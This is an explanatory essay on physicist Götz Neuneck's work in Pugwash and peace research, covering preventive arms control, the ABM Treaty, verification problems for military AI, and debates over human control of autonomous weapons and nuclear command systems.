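# Götz Neuneck on arms control for military AI and autonomous weapons

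## Neuneck's career and scientists' responsibility for weapons

Götz Neuneck is a German physicist who has spent about four decades studying how new technologies change weapons and how governments can agree to limit them. For most of that time he worked at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg. He now chairs the Council of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an international body of scientists, scholars and former officials that seeks to abolish nuclear weapons. He has long studied missile defence and weapons in space, and has since added artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces. Much of this work deals with the problem that governments can probably limit a weapon most easily before their armies depend on it, when hardly anyone except scientists and engineers understands what it will do.

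### From Düsseldorf to Hamburg

Neuneck studied physics and philosophy in Düsseldorf from 1976 to 1983, according to the *Curriculum Vitae Götz Neuneck* on the website of ISODARCO, an Italian-based school on disarmament. From 1984 to 1987 he worked in Starnberg, near Munich, in a Max Planck Society group with Horst Afheldt and the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Weizsäcker had directed a Max Planck institute there from 1970 to 1980, where researchers worked on arms control, economics, the environment and foreign aid, according to Physics Today's *Obituary of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker*. Physics Today's *Horst Afheldt* (2016) reports that Afheldt, who had studied physics and law, led the institute's group on security.

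At Starnberg, Neuneck worked on non-offensive defence, which means equipping and stationing an army so that it can repel an invasion but cannot mount one. A neighbour facing such an army has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to prepare one of its own. On this view, the technical make-up of armed forces can push states towards war or away from it, whatever their governments intend, so a physicist has something to contribute.

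Neuneck joined IFSH in 1989, after a research year that took him to the University of Maryland. Its director was Egon Bahr, the Social Democratic politician who had helped design West Germany's détente with the Soviet bloc. Neuneck's CV gives 1995 as the year of his doctorate in mathematics at the University of Hamburg, while IFSH's page gives 1985, probably by mistake. His listed research subjects at IFSH include missile proliferation, space weapons and preventive arms control, which means limiting a military technology before anyone deploys it. He headed the institute's interdisciplinary group on arms control and disarmament from 2003 and was deputy director until 2019, as Pugwash's *Neuneck* records.

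In May 2005 he also belonged to the German delegation at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. IFSH's *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck* also lists hearings and reports for the German parliament, and projects on the future of warfare with an emphasis on AI and autonomy.

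### The working vocabulary

Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. It includes disarmament, but most agreements stop well short of that. Neuneck notes in his chapter of Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, let each side keep 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries signed it in 2010, extended it in 2021 and let it expire in February 2026.

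Limits of this kind need verification, which means using inspections, sensors or data exchange to check that the parties keep their word. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases, and according to Neuneck the arrangements confirmed compliance until early 2023. This method suits missiles and bombers, because they are large and easy to count, but it doesn't suit software.

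A further difficulty is that some technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb if they run longer. So Pugwash (2025), in a Council statement after its Hiroshima conference, proposed letting Iran enrich uranium to a limited degree under permanent inspection while it gives up its stock enriched to 60%. A ban on centrifuges would have been simpler to check, but it would also have ended the civilian use.

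States that will not accept limits may still accept confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchange and visits, which reduce mistrust without removing any weapons. For instance, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to tell each other in advance about launches of long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack.

Arms control between nuclear powers aims at strategic stability, which means that they have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. Suppose two states each keep missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Neither gains by striking first, because the other could still hit back, and neither has to fire in a hurry when radar shows something odd. If one state learns to track the submarines, the other has to worry about losing them and may feel pressed to use them early. A new sensor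 can therefore weaken stability even if neither state adds weapons.

### Pugwash and unofficial diplomacy

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists published a manifesto warning that nuclear weapons threatened the survival of humanity and asking governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War to the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and the meetings kept the name. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The manifesto is the organisation's founding text. For the manifesto's sixtieth anniversary, Bartosch, Neuneck and Wunderle (2017) compiled *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, a volume on the state of nuclear disarmament.

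Pugwash works mostly through track II and track 1.5 meetings. Nobody speaks for a government in a track II meeting. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity alongside outsiders. Pugwash's council members take part as individuals too, and under the bylaws that Pugwash quotes, they "represent no country, no government, no organization." Participants can therefore discuss compromises that their governments haven't authorised, without embarrassing those governments if the ideas fail. For example, a retired Russian ambassador and an American professor can find out which parts of a proposal the other side would reject and report back to ministries at home.

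In September 2024 Neuneck chaired a working meeting in Vienna on reducing nuclear risks, where he and a colleague met ten others, including Russians and Americans, according to VDW's *Pugwash Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). At Hiroshima in November 2025 he chaired an open session on nuclear reductions. The speakers listed in the programme (Pugwash, 2025) were the retired ambassador Sergey Batsanov, Steven Miller of Harvard and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment. People also carry ideas between government and Pugwash when they change jobs. Tariq Rauf, now a Council member, was an expert with Canada's NPT delegation and helped to formulate the treaty's strengthened review process in 1995.

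Neuneck holds several posts of this sort at once:

| Organisation | What it does | Neuneck's role |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Conferences | Unofficial meetings on nuclear and other weapons | Chair of the Council, which it renewed after a meeting in September 2024 |
| Federation of German Scientists (VDW) | Advises the public and politicians on the consequences of science; founded in 1959, as was the German Pugwash group | Chair of the board and Pugwash representative |
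| German Physical Society | Working group on physics and disarmament | Head since 2001 (Pugwash) or 2003 (his CV) |
| Amaldi Conferences | Meetings of national science academies on arms control | Representative of the Union of German Academies |
| Deep Cuts Commission | German, Russian and American experts on nuclear reductions | Coordinator |

The organisations overlap considerably. Italy's Accademia dei Lincei, the US National Academy of Sciences and Pugwash jointly organised the 23rd Amaldi Conference in Rome in October 2024. Its proceedings, *Nuclear Weapon Risks in a Problematic Time*, cover the danger of nuclear conflict and how scientists might help restart disarmament talks. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, classes the Deep Cuts Commission as a "Track 2.0" body.

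### What scientists owe, and what they have said about AI

When Neuneck retired from IFSH, Hartmut Graßl, a climate physicist and then chair of the VDW, described their shared conviction that scientists must present their findings to the public, advise politicians and prevent the misuse of what they discover. Physicists had learned this the hard way from nuclear fission, he said in remarks reported in IFSH's *Professor Dr. Götz Neuneck retires*. Any scientist can publish and advise, but preventing misuse usually requires the power to stop a programme, which scientists seldom have once a government wants the weapon.

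Members of Neuneck's Council wrote in Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) of a "special responsibility to guide leaders with knowledge, scientific rationale and ethical judgment", and urged scientists to act on the destabilising risks of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Some of this activity is quite modest, such as a two-day workshop of the German Physical Society that October, at which 80 people discussed the opportunities and risks of quantum technologies (Neuneck, *Bericht des Pugwash Beauftragten 2023-2025*, 2025).

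Neuneck's clearest recent text on AI is the opening brief of *The NPT at a Crossroads* (April 2026), written with Karen Hallberg, the Secretary General of Pugwash, and Hussain Al-Shahristani, its President. They argue that AI in nuclear command and control brings new uncertainties and risks of escalation, especially in a crisis. They say all nuclear-armed states should therefore ensure "meaningful human control and oversight" of these systems and give leaders more time to decide. The two demands are connected because a president who has four minutes to judge a machine's warning has little else to rely on.

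Twenty specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry discussed what human control requires in more depth at a Pugwash consultation in Rome on 13 July 2026. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports that they thought it insufficient to place a person "in the loop" if an AI system selects the information that person sees, frames the options or uses up the time for reflection. Decision-makers need to understand the system, be able to challenge its output, have an independent assessment to compare it with, and keep enough time and authority to say no. Without these, a human who approves a recommendation has only nominal control. This test is more demanding than the usual promise that a human will make the final decision, and outsiders would find it much harder to check.

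There is less agreement about what governments should do first. In November 2025 the Pugwash Council held that states needed a common understanding of how AI applies to nuclear systems before they could set specific standards and controls. The report of the July 2026 consultation puts more weight on speed. It says that difficulties with verification should not delay early agreement on core norms, beginning with the rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The emphasis shifted in those eight months, but the two views are compatible because a simple prohibition requires less shared technical understanding than a standard does.

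A second disagreement concerns how much of AI to limit. The July report recommends rules for the weaponisation and application of AI, and advises against trying to regulate all AI development. The day after the consultation, a larger meeting opened at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, with Pugwash as an organising partner. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists Neuneck among the Pugwash participants. In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), the participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also asked governments and companies to enable a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, which would limit the technology itself. The declaration lists no signatories, so it does not show whether Neuneck supports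 a slowdown.

### Advice among rivals

Scientists' advice may count for little when governments see each other as enemies, and recent history gives this doubt a good deal of support. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019. As New START neared its end, Neuneck's Council called renewed American-Russian engagement essential in the Hiroshima Declaration, but the treaty expired three months later. Pugwash could not save these agreements despite its decades of experience and excellent contacts.

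Several of Neuneck's colleagues are pessimistic about arms control. Cesar Jaramillo, a Council member, writes in *The NPT at a Crossroads* that the treaty has become "a stage rather than a forum", where states repeat positions with little prospect of settling anything. He also warns that risk reduction, a modest kind of measure that unofficial meetings tend to produce, can become a substitute for disarmament because it lets nuclear powers look responsible without changing anything basic. Miller, in the same collection, judges that arms control is not seriously on the agenda in Washington, despite officials' statements that they want better treaties.

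The Cold War record offers evidence on the other side. Neuneck, Hallberg and Al-Shahristani write that Pugwash, through "quiet and patient science diplomacy", played an important role in fostering the security environment that led to the NPT. They are leaders of Pugwash themselves, and their claim is hard to test because a security environment has many causes. Independent historians do take Pugwash seriously. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, study it as a transnational political actor with an impact in many countries, though this does not show that any particular treaty would have failed without it. The NPT does at least show that bitter rivals can agree on limits, since Washington and Moscow concluded it when each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other.

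New START also supports this view, within limits. Verification procedures that experts had worked out in calmer times continued to confirm compliance for most of a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they could not continue once Russia suspended its participation. The specialists in Rome similarly judged that better technology, including AI tools for inspectors, cannot settle a political dispute when states are unwilling to cooperate. The more defensible case for the Pugwash model is therefore that, although scientists cannot make governments want an agreement, they can keep some contact going and have workable proposals ready for when governments do want one.

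Private companies do much of today's AI development, a complication that Rotblat's generation did not face to the same degree. The people who built nuclear weapons worked for states, so scientists could reach those in charge by advising states. According to the Rome consultation, AI companies influence which forms of restraint people consider realistic, though they often lack nuclear expertise. The European Leadership Network's commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (27 July 2026) describes efforts to govern AI's nuclear risks as struggling to keep pace with the technology. Pugwash has begun to invite people from industry to its meetings, which participants in Rome particularly welcomed.

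## Preventive arms control: limiting weapons before they are deployed

Most arms control treaties limit weapons that armies already own in large numbers. Preventive arms control starts sooner, while a military technology is still in research, development or testing. Neuneck and his IFSH colleague Reinhard Mutz defined it broadly in *Vorbeugende Rüstungskontrolle* ("Preventive Arms Control"), a volume they edited in 2000. Their definition covers measures that limit, interrupt or end the research and development behind a weapon, as well as bans on military operations that would use the results as weapons. A government can therefore practise preventive arms control without restricting the research, if it bans the military use early enough.

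The book has almost the same title as a report that Mutz, Neuneck and a third IFSH author wrote in 1995 for the German parliament's office of technology assessment. The office had asked seven institutes whether politicians could spot dangerous weapons technology in time to act. Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1997) brought the answers together in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien* and found that governments had tried prevention in some cases, mostly with weapons of mass destruction, but never systematically.

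The case for acting early comes largely from the Cold War. Negotiators usually lagged behind the weapons programmes, and by the time they addressed a new weapon, generals had included it in their plans and companies depended on building it. When negotiators capped one weapon, the two sides put their money into another that the treaty didn't cover. Going first also gave a state only a short advantage. *Die Rolle der Naturwissenschaft* (Neuneck, 2002) compares the main steps of the nuclear arms race. The United States exploded an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and deployed missiles with several separately aimed warheads five years before it. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile one year before the United States. After each step, both countries soon faced a weapon that neither could easily give up. A state that agrees to hold back loses a few years' lead, but in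 return it never has to defend itself against the same weapon.

### How an assessment works

In 2002, Neuneck described preventive arms control as a job for scientists, who should observe how weapons technology develops, analyse it, and work out limits and ways to verify them. For details, he cited a dossier on methods and criteria that he and Christian Mölling had written in 2001. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has worked on the procedure for more than two decades, sets out a similar sequence in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*. He begins with the science and engineering, judges the results by a set of criteria, and then develops options for limits.

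The technical analysis forecasts what physics and engineering will allow, including what an opponent could do in response. The analysts then ask how an army would use the device, which can differ a good deal from what its inventors intended. Petermann and colleagues proposed six criteria for the judgement that follows. On stability and proliferation, they relied heavily on the IFSH report that Neuneck co-wrote.

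| Criterion | Question | Example from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties and trust | Does the technology break an agreement or offer a way round it? | American defences against shorter-range missiles, which came close to what the 1972 treaty on missile defence prohibited |
| Stability | Does it shorten warning times or reward whoever attacks first? | Electromagnetic guns and beam weapons |
| Arms race | Will rivals have to respond to it, and then to each other's responses? | Lasers that blind soldiers, filters against them, and lasers on several frequencies to beat the filters |
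| Humanitarian law | Does it harm people indiscriminately or with special cruelty? | Explosives that ignite a cloud of fuel over a wide area |
| Proliferation | Will it spread, especially to regions in conflict? | Ballistic missiles, which 22 developing countries reportedly owned or wanted |
| Dual use | Can civilian research or trade supply it? | Exports of dual-use goods, about ten times those of conventional arms in 1993 |

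The criteria can conflict, and someone has to weigh the effects against each other even after they are listed in a table. A very precise missile may spare civilians but also tempt a government to strike first, because it can destroy the other side's launchers. Petermann and colleagues grant that better reconnaissance and more reliable weapons sometimes made the Cold War safer, but they think technology on the whole made it more dangerous.

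The last step is to design a limit that states will accept and can check. Altmann points out that this is harder than regulating a civilian product, because a government can impose rules on its own industry but no higher authority can impose them on governments, so every limit on a weapon depends on their consent. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005) applied the criteria to devices built at the scale of molecules, a technology that hardly existed in military form. According to IFSH, Neuneck's own projects followed the same general approach, assessing missiles, space technology and unmanned systems by stated criteria.

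### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best example of these steps. The experts at the time asked much the same questions, though nobody was following Neuneck's or Altmann's scheme.

The United States and the Soviet Union started research on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, soon after the Second World War. By the 1960s the Americans were testing a system called Nike-X and the Soviets one called Galosh. Neuneck notes that an attacker could always defeat a missile defence by adding offensive weapons, which would cost less than the defence. The military problem was more worrying, because missile defences could undermine stability even though they were purely defensive. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. A country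 with such a defence could therefore be tempted to strike first, and its rival would have to fear that it would.

It took years for governments to accept this. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, explain the change with two simple games, in which 3 is a state's best outcome and 0 its worst:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Both states arm | 1 each | 2 each |
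| Both hold back | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one arms | 3 for that state, 0 for the other | 3 for that state, 0 for the other |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, a state does better by arming, whatever the other does. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both states would prefer joint restraint to a race. If they play repeatedly, each can hold back as long as the other does and arm when the other arms. Because weapons take years to develop, there is time to respond. In a deadlock, both states want the race, so there is nothing to negotiate. Dickow and colleagues place the superpowers in a deadlock until the mid-1960s. A network of scientists and nuclear strategists then persuaded Washington that a race in missile defence would make America less safe, even though America was ahead. They also persuaded their Soviet colleagues through scientific exchanges, and the deadlock ended because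 the two states' preferences had changed.

The treaty allowed each side a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites. It banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. This ban was preventive in the strict sense. The limit on land-based interceptors came after both sides had built and tested their systems, though it made further modernisation unattractive.

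Since radars and rockets also have civilian uses, the negotiators counted a missile or radar as part of an ABM system only if a state had built, deployed or tested it for that role. The treaty therefore did not restrict space programmes. Each side checked compliance using its own satellites and other sensors, without inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's. These sensors could not detect work inside a laboratory, so in practice the ban on development took effect only when a state began to test in the open.

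Another obstacle was that the United States had better ABM technology and so stood to give up more. But the Soviet Union was building new heavy missiles, which Washington wanted to stop. Negotiators dealt with both issues in parallel in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and each side gained something.

SALT froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, an omission that Petermann and colleagues describe as deliberate. The United States had deployed missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union first tested one in 1973, the year after the treaty. The arms race moved to warheads, and negotiators did not begin to correct the omission until the START treaties of the 1990s. A limit on multiple warheads in the late 1960s would have been preventive arms control of the kind Neuneck and Mutz had in mind, but by 1972 it was too late to prevent deployment,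 at least on the American side.

The superpowers probably gave up missile defence partly because it didn't work. The American system, Safeguard, ran for a few months in 1975 before the military shut it down, because Soviet missiles with multiple warheads would have overwhelmed it. But the United States still wanted missile defence long afterwards. Deploying the partly space-based defences that President Reagan proposed in 1983 would have broken the treaty, and they never left the development stage.

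The United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in December 2001. Neuneck wrote at the time that the country had spent $148 billion on missile defence since the 1950s and had no system in service. He expected the withdrawal to lead to an open-ended build-up, which Russia, China and India would answer with more nuclear weapons. Dickow and colleagues see the treaty's end as evidence of how much a preventive agreement depends on what its members believe. The treaty lasted as long as both governments thought restraint made them safer, and it ended when the US government changed its mind.

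### Uncertain forecasts, shared technology and states in the lead

Harald Müller, a political scientist who advised on the 1997 study, observed in 1996 that military planners will not give up a project for the sake of arms control as long as nobody can fully assess the project's potential. Early on, experts know too little to persuade anybody, and by the time they know enough, the armed forces may want the weapon. Petermann and colleagues concede that continuous observation of technology yields at best trends, which are an uncertain basis for decisions. Some researchers have looked for better tools, including Bielefeld and Eurich (2005), whose *Science Roadmapping für Rüstungstechnologie-Folgenabschätzung und präventive Rüstungskontrolle* tests a method for mapping where a science is heading by applying it to military uses of neuroscience.

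Neuneck's forecasts offer modest encouragement for preventive arms control. In 2002 he warned of agile, single-use aircraft no larger than 15 centimetres that soldiers would use, for instance, in house-to-house fighting. He also listed miniature robots built with nanotechnology, small satellites used as weapons, high-energy lasers and microwaves. The small one-way drone did become an important weapon, though usually a larger one than he described, while nanotechnology has mattered much less in war. If governments had acted on the whole list, they would have spent some effort on dangers that did not materialize. But an early assessment can lead to closer study, which takes little effort, rather than straight to a ban.

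Dual use is a harder problem, and it has got worse. Civilian products used to come out of military research, but armies now increasingly adopt civilian inventions. Pflanz, in *Neue Militärtechnologie*, concludes that more and more researchers and companies may unintentionally produce something of military value. Controls on such a wide range of research would harm medicine and industry, and many states would see laboratory inspectors as spies. Dickow and colleagues therefore think it makes little sense to ban whole branches of technology. They recommend the ABM Treaty's approach of prohibiting particular developments for military purposes while leaving civilian work alone.

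Preventive arms control mostly fails for software. A cyberattack relies on knowing a network's weaknesses, and defenders need the same knowledge to repair them. Spies, criminals and soldiers also use nearly identical tools. A ban would thus weaken the defence of every state that obeyed it and increase the reward for cheating. So Dickow and colleagues find bans on specific information technologies hardly achievable and prefer international norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. They do see room for bargains of the kind that helped in 1972. For example, the United States might accept norms that restrain its superior cyber forces if Russia and China joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime.

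Neuneck guest-edited a journal issue on non-nuclear arms control, *Chancen für neue nicht-nukleare Rüstungskontrolle?*, which included a blunter article by Tobias Burgers and a colleague, "Keep Dreaming: Cyber Arms Control is Not a Viable Policy Option".

Dickow and colleagues were more hopeful about robotics, where they judged preventive arms control feasible if the leading states first learn how an unchecked race would harm them. That condition is hard to meet because leading states usually expect to win. Petermann and colleagues noted in 1997 that the United States, France and Britain treated military-technological superiority as a core part of their security. Neuneck went further in 2002, describing American planners as racing against a virtual opponent. The planners assumed that future enemies would soon have current American technology, and prepared the next generation of weapons to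 stay ahead of it. The United States then accounted for about two thirds of the world's spending on military research and development. A state in that position has no rival to bargain with, so there can be no exchange like the one that made the ABM Treaty possible.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that states can still sometimes agree to prohibit a weapon before armies introduce it on a large scale. The United States had already developed and tested such lasers. But governments saw hardly any military need for them, so the ban is a weak precedent for weapons that militaries want.

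### Different controls for different stages

Much of the disagreement about whether preventive arms control works comes from treating it as a single measure, usually a ban. What negotiators can limit and observe depends on whether a technology is in basic research, being tested as a prototype or in mass production as a weapon. Satellites can often detect tests in the open, and finished launchers can be counted. At the research stage, little is visible except people, budgets and publications, so openness is a more realistic aim than prohibition.

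Petermann and colleagues discuss a proposal by Müller's institute for an international register of weapons research at the United Nations. Governments would report and briefly describe every project they fund above a certain size. Reporting would be voluntary and at first nobody would verify it, but a group of experts would examine the entries for risks. States that reported nothing would lose access to other states' data. Over time, the register could help governments identify the technologies that most need limits and agree on which research to permit. Its weakness is that governments are least likely to report the most worrying projects. Still, a suspicious gap in a state's entries would give other states a reason to ask questions.

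Such measures also matter for the later stages. Petermann and colleagues warn that preventive arms control, which focuses on technology, lacks a foundation without transparency and confidence-building.

### AI as a candidate

It is already too late to limit much military AI before it is deployed. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), which came out of a workshop at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, lists logistics, training, data analysis and the choice of targets among its uses. Drone makers' innovation cycle has shrunk from years to weeks, far shorter than any treaty negotiation. The same article describes arms control as in a coma at best and blames mostly politics, from American indifference after 2001 to Russia's treaty violations and its invasion of Ukraine. Consistent with this, Neuneck (2025) reported in a lecture in Wuppertal that world military spending had risen by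 6.8 percent after inflation in 2023, the largest increase since 2009.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support arms control for military AI but think it is probably premature, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, such as openness between the leading countries about military AI research. Their main technical concern is verification, which they illustrate with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to trace what happens inside a neural network, but their methods don't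 yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

This argument is strong against treaties that depend on knowing what a model can do, but weaker against limits on particular military uses, some of which leave traces in tests, training and equipment. The German peace research institutes seem to have this wider range of measures in mind. In their joint annual report, Friedensgutachten (2026), they call for cooperative, forward-looking and adaptable regulation, without demanding a halt to the technology. Altmann still defends preventive limits, while acknowledging that emerging military technologies make the assessment especially difficult. Most of these researchers still aim to act early, but for AI they put less hope in a ban on the technology itself.

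New technology may also help the inspectors. Participants in the Frankfurt workshop on this subject thought that public debate about drones and military AI had neglected these opportunities. Friedensgutachten suggests that Germany start with a workshop on the possibilities and problems of AI. It agrees that new technologies can strengthen verification, but adds that other countries must first accept them. When a program picks out a suspicious building among thousands of satellite images, human analysts can examine the image and debate what it shows. But if the program reports a violation based on patterns that nobody can explain, the accused government has an easy excuse to reject the finding.

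## Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Neuneck set out his view in a chapter of *The World We Want to Live In*, edited by Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues for the Federation of German Scientists. He wrote it in about 2021, when many countries had armed drones but people still steered most of them. His main concern was whether states could limit the move from remote control to autonomy before their armies came to rely on it.

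### From remote control to autonomy

Neuneck starts with drones because he expects autonomous weapons to develop from them. In 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 states acquired them by 2019, and 11 of those used Chinese models. In 2020 Azerbaijan combined drones with tanks and artillery in a 44-day war against Armenia. Azerbaijani forces destroyed radar stations with the Israeli Harop, a single-use drone that flies over a combat zone until it detects a target.

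Some drones already take off and land by themselves. Neuneck lists research, including work on pattern recognition, sensors, machine learning and robotics, that could let them do much more. In one American test, fighter aircraft released 103 Perdix drones, each weighing 290 grams, which communicated with each other to work out whether they had completed their mission. The Pentagon spent nearly $15 billion on unmanned systems from 2016 to 2018. In Europe, Britain was developing a stealth drone called Taranis, while France, Germany and Spain planned a fighter with unmanned escorts. The military reasons developers give for autonomy are that a drone may lose its radio link and that combat may move too fast for a remote operator.

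In his chapter, Neuneck sorts weapons into three levels. An automated weapon, such as a landmine or the Patriot air defence system, follows programmed commands without variation. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as the British Brimstone missile, carries out certain phases of an operation alone. A fully autonomous weapon would take over human cognitive abilities, such as planning its goals. Neuneck gives no example of one. He concludes that autonomous weapons don't exist yet, or at least that nobody can clearly distinguish them from automated weapons with some autonomous functions.

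Other definitions are much broader. In 2012 the Pentagon counted as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if a human supervises it and can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons similarly. Fersen (2026) reports in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that the ICRC's examples include air defences and systems that protect tanks by shooting at incoming projectiles. Armies have long used these systems, and many follow simple fixed rules without any AI.

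Under Neuneck's narrow definition, autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so states could still practise preventive arms control. Under the broad one, states have owned such weapons for decades, and a treaty has to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) chose the broad approach. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes these systems as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This approach is probably more useful for a treaty, since lawyers can argue more easily about whether a person intervened than about whether a machine has human cognitive abilities.

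### What a person decides

Military planners divide an attack into five steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack and engaging it. Suppose a drone circles over a road behind the front. Its camera finds a truck, and its software fixes the truck's position, tracks it and classifies it as a rocket launcher with a score of 90 percent. The truck is driving at 60 kilometres an hour towards a village two kilometres away, so it will arrive in two minutes.

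If an operator has to approve each strike, the drone sends her its pictures and waits, and it doesn't attack if the radio link fails. She decides whether the truck is a rocket launcher or is carrying something like drainpipes, whether an attack would harm civilians out of proportion to its military value, and whether to wait for a better picture. These decisions correspond to the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

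If the operator can only abort, the software selects the truck itself and announces that the drone will strike in 15 seconds. The drone attacks unless she stops it, so a distraction or a jammed signal leads to an attack. If she supervises ten drones and three of them announce strikes at once, she has five seconds for each, which is enough to read a label but hardly enough to study an image.

If no operator is present, the commander makes the last human decision at launch, when he chooses the area, the length of the patrol and the type of target. He may know that the road is empty at dawn, but refugees may be using it by noon, and nobody then weighs their safety against the value of destroying the truck. The commander controls this attack only through the limits he set in advance. His control weakens the longer the drone flies and the larger its area, a view the ICRC shares, according to Fersen.

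Human approval can also be nominal, as the Pugwash consultation in Rome warned about nuclear decisions. Rohrbach (2026) points out in *Maschine am Abzug* that AI already suggests which people armed forces should kill.

Lawyers have therefore tried to describe what effective control requires. The Bundestag's research service did so in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a brief for a member of parliament. Like the participants in Rome, the service asks that people understand the system and be able to intervene effectively. It adds that they must be able to predict and monitor the system's behaviour and assign responsibility. It treats lost links and swarms as special cases, because designers must decide beforehand whether a drone that cannot reach its operator should fly home or attack alone, and because one person cannot follow what a hundred drones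 are doing.

### Responsibility, escalation and arms races

The legal argument in Neuneck's chapter is that as people lose influence over combat, it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, and the programmer may know nothing about the place where it happened. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, an online course on non-proliferation, calls this a "responsibility gap" and adds that the law addresses humans, so simply delegating their decisions to machines seems improper. Neuneck also cites the Martens Clause, which appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience to protect civilians and soldiers where no treaty applies.

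Neuneck raises the ethical question of whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill an enemy, but he doesn't develop it far. Some researchers think it is the central question. If letting a machine make that decision is wrong in itself, it stays wrong even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Technical progress could weaken the legal argument more, because better software could reduce the number of unlawful attacks that anyone has to answer for.

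Neuneck focuses most on security. Enemies can jam autonomous weapons, feed them false signals or hack them, and a weapon that learns may behave unpredictably. Such failures are especially dangerous in a crisis, when automated warfare leaves people less time to think. For example, a patrol drone on a tense border might misread a warning shot as an attack and fire back. If the other side's drones respond within seconds, both governments may learn about the battle only after it has begun.

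He also expects an arms race. A country facing a neighbour's superior autonomous weapons would probably buy more weapons or change its strategy. Much of the hardware and software is dual-use and freely available, so weaker states and armed groups could fit weapons to commercial systems or copy captured ones. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) drew on the history of the Cold War and the use of remote-controlled drones, and similarly expected autonomous weapons to spread, set off an arms race and make crises less stable.

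Neuneck concedes that drones may sometimes make full-scale war less likely, because they give commanders better information about what is happening on the ground and because operators who are in no danger can make decisions without fear.

### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons also claim that the weapons will be more precise. Neuneck accepts that drones can hit a target more accurately than cluster munitions, but he replies that civilian deaths depend mainly on how carefully people plan the attack. He cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures that American drones killed between 8,858 and 16,901 people in four countries from 2010 to 2020, 10 to 13 percent of them civilians. The figures show that an accurate weapon does not prevent mistakes about who will be hit, but because people selected those targets, they cannot show whether software would choose better or worse.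 Software that doesn't tire or panic might make fewer such mistakes, and Neuneck offers no test results that would rule this out.

Governments also have a duty to protect their soldiers. In the German debate about arming the Heron TP, an Israeli drone, supporters argued that it would protect German troops. Neuneck answers that combat drones are particularly effective in attacks on weaker enemies, and that autonomous weapons could lower the inhibition against using force. But he also criticizes the drone's opponents, since a ban in one country would not automatically make war less likely.

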